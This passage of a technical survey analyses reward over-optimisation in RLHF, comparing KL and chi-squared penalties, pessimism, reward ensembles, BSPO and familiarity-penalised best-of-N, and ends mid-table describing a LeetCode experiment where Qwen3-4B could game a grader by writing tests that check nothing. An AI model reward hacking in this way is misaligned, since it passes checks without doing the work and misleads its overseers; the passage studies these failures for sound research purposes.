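A KL penalty may help keep text fluent and varied even when the reward is perfect. Several theorems address whether it also protects a policy from errors in a learned reward. Most bound how far the trained policy falls short of a better one and how quickly that shortfall shrinks as the amount of data grows.

### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

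Huang and colleagues assume that both responses in every preference pair come from the reference policy, π_ref. The coverage coefficient C(π) of a policy π is then 1 plus its χ² divergence from π_ref. It equals 1 for π_ref and 100 for a policy that always gives an answer that π_ref gives 1% of the time.

The amount of data needed depends on C for the policy we hope to match under a single-policy guarantee, and on the largest C of any policy the learner might produce under an all-policy guarantee. In the earlier example, the reference policy takes the safe action half the time and each of the two rare actions once in 20,000 responses. C is therefore 2 for always taking the safe action and 20,000 for always taking either rare one. To match the policy that always takes the safe action, a learner with a single-policy guarantee needs data in proportion to 2. With only an all-policy guarantee,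 the requirement scales with 20,000 instead.

Single-policy guarantees usually come from pessimism, which means using a lower estimate of a policy's value where the data leave that value uncertain. They also ensure that the learned policy is never much worse than π_ref, because π_ref has a coefficient of 1.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large error

Let e_ref be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from the reference policy. More data reduce this error, but the trained policy writes different responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error is at most

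E_π|error| = E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref) |error|] ≤ √C(π) × e_ref

(Strictly, the errors are in the difference between two responses' rewards, because comparisons reveal nothing else.)

Suppose e_ref is 0.001, and a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million samples. The reward model could be wrong by 1 on that response without exceeding e_ref, so the policy's average reward could be 0.1 too high. The bound gives the same figure, since C is about 10,000. The KL divergence is only 1.06. If the response were a hundred times rarer, the possible error would be ten times larger, but the KL divergence would rise only to 1.52.

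This difference determines whether a penalty can cancel the error. With a penalty of λC, the remaining overestimate is at most √C e_ref − λC. For any C, this is at most e_ref²/(4λ), or 0.000005 when λ = 0.05. A KL penalty gives no similar limit. A policy that always writes the one-in-a-million response may have its reward overestimated by 1, while the KL penalty is only 0.05 × 13.8 = 0.69.

A larger λ would help, but it also keeps the policy from using good responses. Huang and colleagues argue that λ must shrink as the dataset grows for the policy to approach the best well-covered policy. KL's limit on π/π_ref grows exponentially as λ shrinks, which makes it useless for small λ. With R_max = 1 and λ = 0.01, the limit is about 10⁴³, compared with about 100 for their mixed χ² penalty.

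### From DPO to χPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the KL-penalised optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = λ log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Let z_w and z_l be the ratios π/π_ref for the preferred and rejected responses. The loss for one pair is then

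−log σ(λ log z_w − λ log z_l)

Huang and colleagues repeat the derivation with another penalty. For a penalty of the form λ E_{π_ref}[f(z)], setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(x,y) = λ f′(z) + a constant for the prompt

For KL, f(z) is z log z, whose derivative is log z + 1. The mixed penalty adds half the χ² divergence, so f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative is z + log z. The new algorithm, χPO, therefore replaces log z with z + log z in DPO's loss. It also clips the difference between the terms for the chosen and rejected responses to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max.

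The extra z limits how far the policy must move to express a preference. Suppose one response is worth 1 point more than another, and the policy generates the worse one as often as the reference does. With λ = 0.1, DPO has to make the better response about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, while χPO has to make it 8.8 times as likely.

In the case with two rare actions, suppose the reward model wrongly gives the worthless one a score of 1, and λ = 0.05. The KL-penalised policy takes that action 69% of the time, whereas the policy with the mixed penalty takes it 0.05% of the time and the safe action 99.9% of the time. Under KL, the safe action's probability falls from 50% to 31%, even though the safe action appears in the data and the rare one does not. Huang and colleagues note that this resembles a puzzling pattern in DPO training, where the preferred and rejected responses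 both become less likely.

### The guarantee for χPO

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy, with no penalty subtracted, and let n be the number of preference pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π at once and up to a constant factor,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ A√C(π) + λC(π) + A²/λ, where A = V_max e^(2R_max) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The λC(π) term is the loss from holding the policy back from good responses, and A²/λ is the remaining over-optimisation. Choosing λ = A/√C(π) makes all three terms equal, so the shortfall is proportional to √(C(π)/n) and halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

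This choice of λ requires knowing C for the policy to be matched, and Huang and colleagues have no way to find the best λ from the data. Setting λ = A avoids the problem, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R_max. It also assumes that the available policies include the optimum of the mixed objective, and that the rewards any available policy implies for two responses differ by at most V_max.

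The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of e^(2R_max), which is 7.4 for a reward range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. Huang and colleagues call this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, people choose a response that is 9 points better 99.988% of the time and one that is 10 points better 99.995% of the time, so distinguishing these gaps takes a great many comparisons.

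Another proposed remedy keeps DPO's loss and adds a supervised term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's responses. Earlier proofs that this works assumed that the set of policies is convex, meaning that a blend of any two policies' probabilities is also in the set. Generally, no setting of a language model's weights reproduces such a blend exactly. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, DPO plus the supervised term has no single-policy guarantee, and it fails in the case with two rare actions. The supervised term differs from a forward KL penalty only by a constant. As in the earlier three-action example, that penalty gives little weight to a rare action the policy has begun to favour.

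Huang and colleagues also consider preferences that no set of scores can explain, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They prove that no algorithm can then have a single-policy guarantee. A self-play version of χPO needs coverage of more than one policy but not of all policies.

### Faster rates for reward minus the penalty

Another group of papers judges a policy by the penalised objective itself:

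J_λ(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π‖π_ref)

The derivation of the KL-penalised optimum π* showed that a policy's shortfall on this measure is exactly λ KL(π̂‖π*). If the reward model is wrong by at most e on any response, the exponents r/λ in the two policies' formulas differ by at most e/λ. A standard bound on the KL divergence between such policies then gives

shortfall ≤ λ × ½(e/λ)² = e²/(2λ)

The error in a learned reward typically shrinks like 1/√n, so this shortfall shrinks like 1/n. With λ = 1, an error of 0.1 causes a shortfall of at most 0.005. A hundred times as much data would reduce the error to 0.01 and the maximum shortfall to 0.00005.

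This argument works only if the reward model is accurate on every response, which amounts to all-policy coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, weaken that requirement to coverage of the single policy π*. Their pessimistic algorithm for KL fits the rewards by least squares, subtracts a margin from each estimate and applies the usual KL formula to the result.

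The margin is proportional to a quantity D, which measures how far two plausible reward functions can disagree about an action when they nearly agree on the data. D² is the largest possible ratio of their squared disagreement about that action to their average squared disagreement over the data. With one state and a separate table entry for each action, an action that makes up 1% of the data has D² = 100, and one that makes up 25% has D² = 4. The rarer action's estimate is therefore lowered five times as much.

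Zhao and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for KL. The bound grows in proportion to the largest value of π*/π_ref, so no algorithm can fully avoid the effect of poor coverage.

For some other penalties, they need neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. These are penalties where f is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative never falls below some α > 0. For KL, the second derivative is 1/z, which approaches zero as z grows. For χ² it is constant, and for the mixed penalty it is 1 + 1/z. With a strongly convex f, a short convexity argument bounds the shortfall by

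E_{π_ref}[(r̂ − r)²] / (2αλ)

where r̂ is the estimated reward. This error is an average over the reference policy's own responses, which are the ones in the data. A χ² term therefore has an advantage over KL on this measure too.

### Games and random transitions

Two papers from 2026 use a KL penalty without pessimism. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies a game in which two players each choose a response to a prompt, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The payoff could be the chance that people prefer the first player's response. The learner estimates the payoffs by least squares and computes the equilibrium, with each player penalized for its KL divergence from π_ref. The shortfall shrinks like 1/n, whereas the proven rate for an earlier pessimistic method was 1/√n.

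The data must cover everything either player might do while the opponent plays its equilibrium policy, which is known to be necessary in two-player games. But with only one player, this condition would require the data to cover every policy, so the result does not show that KL can replace pessimism when the data cover only one good policy.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, extend the approach to m players with different rewards. They state the coverage condition in terms of the known reference policy, since nobody can check whether data cover an unknown equilibrium. They conclude that KL regularisation is enough by itself, but their bound contains a factor of exp(m/λ). For two players with rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is 7.4 at λ = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at λ = 0.05. The exponential that Huang and colleagues object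 to therefore appears in the amount of data required instead of in the policy's probability ratios.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) keeps pessimism in its algorithm for tasks with many steps and random outcomes. The algorithm has a nearly optimal rate when λ is at least 1.4H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the most total reward a policy can earn when each step gives at most 1. Without pessimism, a learner that treats its estimated environment as correct can lose a constant fraction of H when λ is below about H/log n. This can happen even when the data cover the optimum well, if one state has many rarely tried actions. Liu measures the loss by reward minus the KL term, so KL is insufficient in this case even under that measure.

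### Where the two sides really differ

The case with two rare actions confirms this. At λ ≈ 0.054 and with the wrong reward model, the KL-penalised policy takes the worthless action half the time and the safe one half the time. Its true reward is 0.25, the same as the reference policy's. Subtracting its KL penalty, also 0.25, makes it look even worse, with a penalised score of 0. The reference policy scores 0.25 on the same measure, and always taking the safe action scores 0.46.

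The choice of measure does explain the difference between 1/n and 1/√n. For any policy π that we want to match,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (shortfall on J_λ) + λ KL(π‖π_ref)

Suppose π has a KL divergence of 5 from the reference, and its true reward can exceed that of π̂ by at most 0.01. If each term on the right is allowed half of that gap, λ can be at most 0.001. Under the fast bounds, the data required is proportional to 1/(λ × shortfall). Halving the allowed gap halves both λ and the shortfall, so it takes four times the data, the same scaling as the slower rate.

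The theorems also differ in which policy the data have to cover. Huang and colleagues compare χPO with any policy, including one that always takes the safe action. The bounds for J_λ compare the learner with the penalised optimum. When λ is small, that optimum favours the action with the highest true reward, which the data may hardly contain.

| Result | How it measures success | Separate pessimistic margin | What the data must cover |
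|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, mixed χ² | True reward | No, the penalty does this work | The policy to be matched |
| Zhao and colleagues, KL | Reward minus penalty | Yes | The penalised optimum |
| Zhao and colleagues, strongly convex f | Reward minus penalty | No | No condition |
| Zhang and colleagues, two-player games | Penalised payoff | No | Every deviation by one player from equilibrium |
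| Chen and Zhang, many players | Penalised payoff | No | Every deviation by one player from the reference |
| Liu, random transitions | Reward minus penalty | Yes | The penalised optimum |

The theorems are compatible, but they only partly settle the dispute. A KL penalty makes learning fast when its weight λ is large compared with the rewards, because the target policy then stays close to the data. When λ is small, the proofs require pessimism, broader coverage or an exponential amount of data. Liu cites a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues that fits this pattern. It shows that KL without pessimism is enough for preference data, but the bound includes a factor exponential in the reward range divided by λ.

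### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The theorems so far assume that rewards are bounded and that more data reduces the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus a fixed error that can be arbitrarily large. The result depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with extreme scores.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding u falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

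e^(tu) P(reward > u) → ∞ as u → ∞, for every t > 0

Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any KL limit above zero, some policy within that limit has an average proxy reward above M.

The proof raises the probability of scores above u to c/u, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, since the policy earns u or more in a fraction c/u of cases. The KL cost is roughly

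(c/u) log [(c/u) / P(reward > u)]

Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds u is u⁻³, and c is 10. At u = 1,000, the policy raises that chance from one in a billion to 1%, which adds about 15 to the average reward with a KL divergence of 0.15. At u = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the chance were e^(−u) instead, the divergence would stay near 10 however large u became.

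Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, its average under a new policy approaches the reference average as the KL divergence between the two policies goes to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true reward approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's. The argument applies to language models because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

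The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy tails, the penalised objective has no maximum at any λ, because the normalising sum in the KL formula is infinite. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could leave room for real improvement. They worry more about training that holds KL fixed, where they expect training to push the policy toward more extreme errors at the expense of quality. They support this expectation with a toy model rather than a proof.

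Limiting the χ² divergence closes the loophole when the errors have finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most the errors' standard deviation under π_ref times √χ². In the example with u⁻³, the χ² divergence grows from 100,000 at u = 1,000 to 100 million at u = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence shrinks.

Bounded rewards also rule out the catastrophe. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to R_max √(KL/2). At KL = 0.01, the limit is 0.07 when R_max = 1, but 71 when R_max = 1,000, which is little protection.

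The evidence on actual reward models is limited but mostly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha and a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters. The Pythia-based model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat also looked roughly normal.

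Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Neither test rules out heavy tails in other reward models. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

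Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome, and they say independence seems to fail in practice. For example, a reward model might overrate long answers, and length also affects how useful an answer is.

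### A lower reward where the model is uncertain

Pessimism can also enter through the reward itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each response's single score with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. An imagined adversary then picks a worse distribution q, but pays λ KL(q‖p) for moving away from p. The effective reward is

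min over q: E_q[r] + λ KL(q‖p) = −λ log E_p[exp(−r/λ)]

The algebra is the same as for the KL-penalised policy, except that the sign of the reward is reversed, so the adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/λ).

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this choice is also normal, with its mean lowered by σ²/λ. The KL cost of the shift is σ²/(2λ²), which becomes σ²/(2λ) after multiplying by λ. Adding the two parts gives

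μ − σ²/λ + σ²/(2λ) = μ − σ²/(2λ)

With λ = 0.05, a response with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has an effective reward of 0.9. One with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.3 has an effective reward of 0.6, so it ranks lower despite its higher μ.

The minus sign comes from the adversary, not from the normal posterior alone. In the Bayesian reading of RLHF, where exp(r/λ) is the likelihood, averaging over the uncertain reward gives λ log E_p[exp(r/λ)], which is μ + σ²/(2λ). Uncertainty then raises a response's score, so in the example the second response would score 2.4 and the first 1.1. A learner that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty would use μ and ignore σ.

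Hahami and colleagues also use the same λ for the adversary and the policy for simplicity, but note that the two could differ. The formula still connects three existing rules for combining several reward models. A very large λ gives their average score, and a very small λ gives the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. Researchers previously chose that multiplier by tuning.

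The normal formula can be far too pessimistic when the reward models' scores form separate clusters. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it 0. With λ = 1, the exact expression gives 1.18 and the normal formula gives 1.24. With λ = 0.05, the exact expression gives 0.08, but the normal formula gives −5.5, far below the lowest score of 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as a default, because a few reward models are not enough to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

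The approach depends on σ being large where the reward model is wrong, so it fails when the reward models share a mistake, as an ensemble of critics fails when the critics share one.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that maximising the worst-case reward can be too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same possible reward function. Suppose two responses have estimated rewards of 1 and 0, and the true rewards may differ from these by up to 2 in total. Maximising the worst-case reward gives a 50–50 split, the same as if the estimates were equal. Minimising the worst-case regret gives the first response 75%. In their experiments, their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43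 without an explicit KL penalty, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case reward method.

### Assumptions that language models may not satisfy

Huang et al. and Zhao et al. both assume that the reference policy produced the data, which may not be true of a public preference dataset. If it isn't, a χ² penalty measured from π_ref would no longer track the reward model's error, and a KL penalty wouldn't track it either.

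Both analyses also assume that the learner can choose a correct answer, either the true reward function or a policy that is optimal for it. The error then goes to zero with more data. But if labellers consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, more comparisons will only teach the learner that preference more precisely. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one set of scores explains everyone's choices, although InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed with each other.

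Even where the assumptions hold, χPO's guarantee may be too loose to be informative for a large model. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that log|Π| is about 8 × 10¹⁰. With a million comparisons, R_max = 1 and V_max = 2, the quantity A in the guarantee is about 4,000, although the true reward cannot exceed 1. A finer measure of the network's complexity could give a smaller number, but the theorem does not supply one for language models.

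Long responses also make coverage poor. If a policy's coverage coefficient is only 1.1 for each token and the tokens are independent, the coefficient for a 200-token response is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, while the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most about 19. A guarantee in terms of C therefore requires an enormous dataset to match a policy that differs only slightly from the reference at each token.

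The proofs about KL and χ² penalties describe the exact optimum of an objective or equilibrium of a game. Real training takes a limited number of noisy steps and may stop well short of the optimum, as happened in the early sentiment experiment with GPT-2. Stopping early can protect a policy from errors that the optimal policy would exploit, so a short run may not show the failures in these proofs. It can also leave a χPO policy far from the one its guarantee describes.

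## Language-model experiments that check the trained reward against a second measure

To see how KL penalties and other remedies work in practice, researchers train a language model on one reward and track a second measure that the training doesn't use. This measure is usually a gold reward model, though some recent studies use answer keys, hidden tests or a separate judge.

### The gold-reward design

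In this design, a large gold model replaces human judges and labels the proxy's training data. Researchers can produce as many labels as they like, change the size of the proxy and check the policy at any point in training, all of which would be too expensive with human judges.

Human labellers often disagree, whereas a gold model always labels the same pair the same way. Some studies add noise by flipping a share of the labels at random, but human errors follow patterns, such as a preference for long answers. The gold model can also share the proxy's errors. If both overrate the same odd response, that response will look like an improvement in the experiment.

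### Gold reward and KL distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, a policy with 1.2 billion, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. They measured the policy's distance from the reference policy as d = √KL(π‖π_ref) and fitted a curve for the gain in gold reward against d for each of two ways of optimising the proxy.

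Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve was

gain = d(a − bd)

For reinforcement learning, the curve was

gain = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are positive numbers, fitted separately for each method and proxy. a sets how steeply the gold reward rises at the start, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-N peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gain falls to zero at a divergence of 25. Larger proxies and more comparisons made over-optimisation less severe.

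Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved from the initial policy. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their other settings.

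It gives later methods a definite baseline. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point is not enough to improve on it, because a larger λ or a shorter run would do the same. A better method has to reach a higher gold reward at the same distance, or keep raising gold reward at distances where KL-penalised training no longer does.

### How BSPO lowers the value of unsupported tokens

In behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), Dai and colleagues apply their support rule by giving unsupported tokens the value Q_min and leaving the Bellman backup unchanged for supported ones. Each modified backup shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates by at least a factor of γ, so repeated backups converge to a single set of values. These values never exceed those from the ordinary backup. A policy that always takes the token with the highest value uses only supported tokens, and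 each further round improves it until it is the best policy within the support.

"Best" here means best according to the reward model. The theorem guarantees that BSPO will find the highest learned reward within the support, but not that the learned reward is accurate there.

ScoreLM, the reward model that supplies π_b, keeps the language model's token-prediction layer and adds a layer that produces the score. Its loss is the usual preference loss plus 0.01 times the next-token prediction loss on the preference data. On test pairs it was about as accurate as a standard reward model, and it needed little extra memory.

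The threshold for support is a token probability of 0.0001. This is lenient, since a model that guessed uniformly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give each one about 0.00003. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold excludes legitimate tokens and the lowest fails to exclude some unfamiliar ones.

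The critic in BSPO estimates the value of the text so far. If the last token was unsupported, the critic's training target is −15, which is meant to be below any value it could otherwise assign. Suppose the policy writes token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. The finished response would score 2 after A and 6 after B, but B is unsupported. In ordinary PPO, the text before the choice is valued at 2.4, so B looks 3.6 better than average and becomes more likely. In BSPO, −15 replaces the 6, so the text before the choice is valued at 0.3 and B looks 15.3 worse than average.

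The effect on training may be much weaker than this. In the paper's pseudocode, the policy update uses PPO's usual blend of short-range and long-range estimates, and the long-range ones include the response's final score of 6. With a blending parameter of 0.95, a common choice, only 5% of the 21-point cut remains in the comparison between A and B. This reduces B's lead from 4 points to about 3, so PPO still trains the policy toward B. On this reading, BSPO acts more like a moderate penalty on each unsupported token than a ban.

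### The BSPO experiments

The policy was Alpaca-7B, a Llama model that Stanford researchers had tuned to follow instructions. Dai and colleagues trained a gold model from Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. They used the gold model to relabel 30,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those pairs.

They first checked whether the proxy is less accurate on responses that contain unsupported tokens. They collected responses from ordinary PPO training and paired each with the original model's response to the same prompt. When the new response contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs. When it contained an unsupported token, agreement was 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. This was the widest gap among three runs. The other two gave 71.56%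 against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%, so the average gap was about 14 points.

That gap could have causes other than unfamiliar tokens. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and by then training had been pushing the policy toward responses the proxy overrates for some time. Late responses would therefore tend to be overrated even if every token in them were familiar. Length also matters, because a single unsupported token puts a response in the unsupported group. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, 10% of 100-token responses contain one, but 39% of 500-token responses do. PPO's responses grew until they approached the maximum length.

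In the main experiment, BSPO's gold reward kept rising with each of the three proxies and finished highest, while most of the other methods over-optimised. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the methods that over-optimised and stayed low under BSPO. The low count confirms that BSPO worked as designed, whatever the exact strength of its penalty on unsupported tokens, but it isn't independent evidence that such tokens cause over-optimisation.

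Dai and colleagues ran the standard KL penalty at several weights and plotted gold reward against distance from Alpaca-7B. The KL-penalised policies began to lose gold reward at distances where BSPO was still improving. This is the best evidence in the paper that support matters separately from distance. Gao and colleagues did not find this kind of advantage for the KL penalty itself. BSPO's pseudocode also includes a KL penalty, which complicates the comparison with the KL-only method, though Dai and colleagues say they kept it fair.

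It is uncertain how much of this would hold with human judges. Flipping 15% of the proxy's training labels lowered every method's gold reward but left BSPO ahead, and BSPO also kept improving on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm. In a further test without the gold model, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o in place of human judges to compare the policies with the original Alpaca-7B.

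| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The reward model's scores rose throughout for all three methods, so PPO shows over-optimisation here without any synthetic labels. But the table has no run with a KL penalty, which most developers would use. GPT-4o is also closely related to the model that rated UltraFeedback, so the experiment involves no human judgement at any stage.

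BSPO differs from the KL penalty in at least two ways. It measures familiarity against the reward model's data instead of the original policy, and it applies a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. The baselines don't separate these effects. ScoreLM's language layer could have supplied the reference distribution for an ordinary KL penalty, which would have shown whether the threshold adds anything once the penalty refers to the reward model's data. The experiment supports measuring distance from that data, but it gives weaker evidence on whether to constrain support or density.

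### Reward-model ensembles

Ensemble methods need no estimate of support, but they assume that separately trained reward models will disagree about unfamiliar responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways of combining scores in the gold-reward design, with and without random errors in 25% of the labels. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a multiple of the variance. The latter has the same form as the rule that Hahami and colleagues later derived for normally distributed rewards.

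If four reward models score a response 3, 3, 3 and −1, the worst-case score is −1. The uncertainty-weighted score, with a multiplier of 0.5, is the mean minus half the variance, or 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. If all four models wrongly score the response 3, both rules return 3.

Coste and colleagues found that these rules almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling. Under PPO, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. Neither the ensemble nor the KL penalty was enough alone, so they seem to have partly different effects.

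*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results. Its reward models performed similarly on familiar data but gave very different rewards after a policy was optimised against them. Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in fine-tuning seed. Even then, some reward hacking (raising the reward by exploiting its flaws) remained because every member had the same weakness.

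The ensembles that BSPO beat were of the weaker kind. Dai and colleagues trained four reward models from the same pretrained network and changed only the random seed. Under the uncertainty-weighted version, responses lengthened almost to the limit, much as they did under plain PPO. If all four models scored long answers highly, that would explain the result, because they would not disagree about those answers. A fairer test of ensembles would use members with different pretraining, but that takes far more compute than adding a language layer to one model.

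### χPO and DPO

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task that Stiennon and colleagues had used. DPO's summaries got worse with longer training, especially when λ was small, while χPO's deteriorated much less. The theory predicts this pattern because, when λ is small, the KL penalty lets probability ratios grow exponentially, whereas the added χ² term does not.

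The experiment tests a narrower claim than the BSPO experiment does. DPO and χPO learn only from recorded pairs and never send new text to a reward model, so training does not search for responses that the reward model overrates. Dai and colleagues argue that DPO's problem is closer to overfitting, but they still compared DPO with their own method.

| Method | Win rate against Alpaca-7B | Against PPO | Against BSPO |
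|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 70.6% | 66.6% | 29.7% |

The supervised term helped a little. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' proof that the term gives no single-policy guarantee, because the proof concerns a worst case that this dataset need not resemble. The second column is only weak evidence in DPO's favour, because the PPO run had no KL penalty and had badly over-optimised. The table does not include χPO, and none of the published comparisons described here tests the two remedies with the most developed theory against each other.

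### Pessimistic best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is an unusually clean test because it doesn't change the policy. Every response comes from the original model, so it is in that model's support. Selection makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, and the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.2 for N = 512. If accuracy still falls as N grows, the selection must be exploiting the reward model.

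Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran this test on reasoning problems with known answers, so the second measure was correctness rather than another network's score. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers to each problem, and a general-purpose reward model called OASST selected one.

Their remedy subtracts a measure of unfamiliarity from each score. They take the internal features that the frozen reward model computes for a response and train a second, smaller network to predict them from typical responses. On an unusual response the prediction tends to be poor, so its squared error serves as the penalty:

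adjusted score = r(x,y) − λ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The idea comes from exploration in online reinforcement learning, where a large prediction error is rewarded because it marks something new. Here a large error is penalized instead. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the other two datasets test whether it transfers.

| Dataset | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
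|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Familiarity alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Familiarity alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

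A divergence of about 5 was enough to lower the accuracy of the reward model's choices on BigBench-Hard to 1.7%. Picking answers at random would have kept accuracy at the policy's ordinary level, so the reward model was ranking wrong answers first.

The penalty clearly reduced the damage, but on two of the three datasets, selecting by familiarity alone worked better than combining the reward model with the penalty. This weakens the case that the penalty works by correcting a useful reward. Typical answers to a reasoning problem are often correct, so choosing the most typical one may work for the same reason that a majority vote does. The same rule could do much worse in open-ended writing, where the best response may well be unusual.

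The penalty also worked better when the predictor learned to predict the reward model's features. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the features of a random network instead, the best accuracy at N = 512 on GSM8K was 74.9%, compared with 81.0%. But they trained the predictor on the policy's own answers rather than the reward model's training data, so "familiar" here means typical of π_ref, as it does for the KL penalty.

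### A coding test with an exploitable grader

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, also tested KL penalties on a grader with a known loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The grader let the model define its own test function and gave full reward if that function ran without an error, so a function that tested nothing earned as much as a correct solution. The second measure was a set of genuine tests. The researchers counted a response as reward hacking if its own test function ran without an error but its solution was wrong.

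They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has no critic and scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They trained the model only under one system prompt, which cast it as a programmer, and tested it under that prompt and three others.

| Training | Correct, training prompt | Correct, average of four prompts | Hacking, training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
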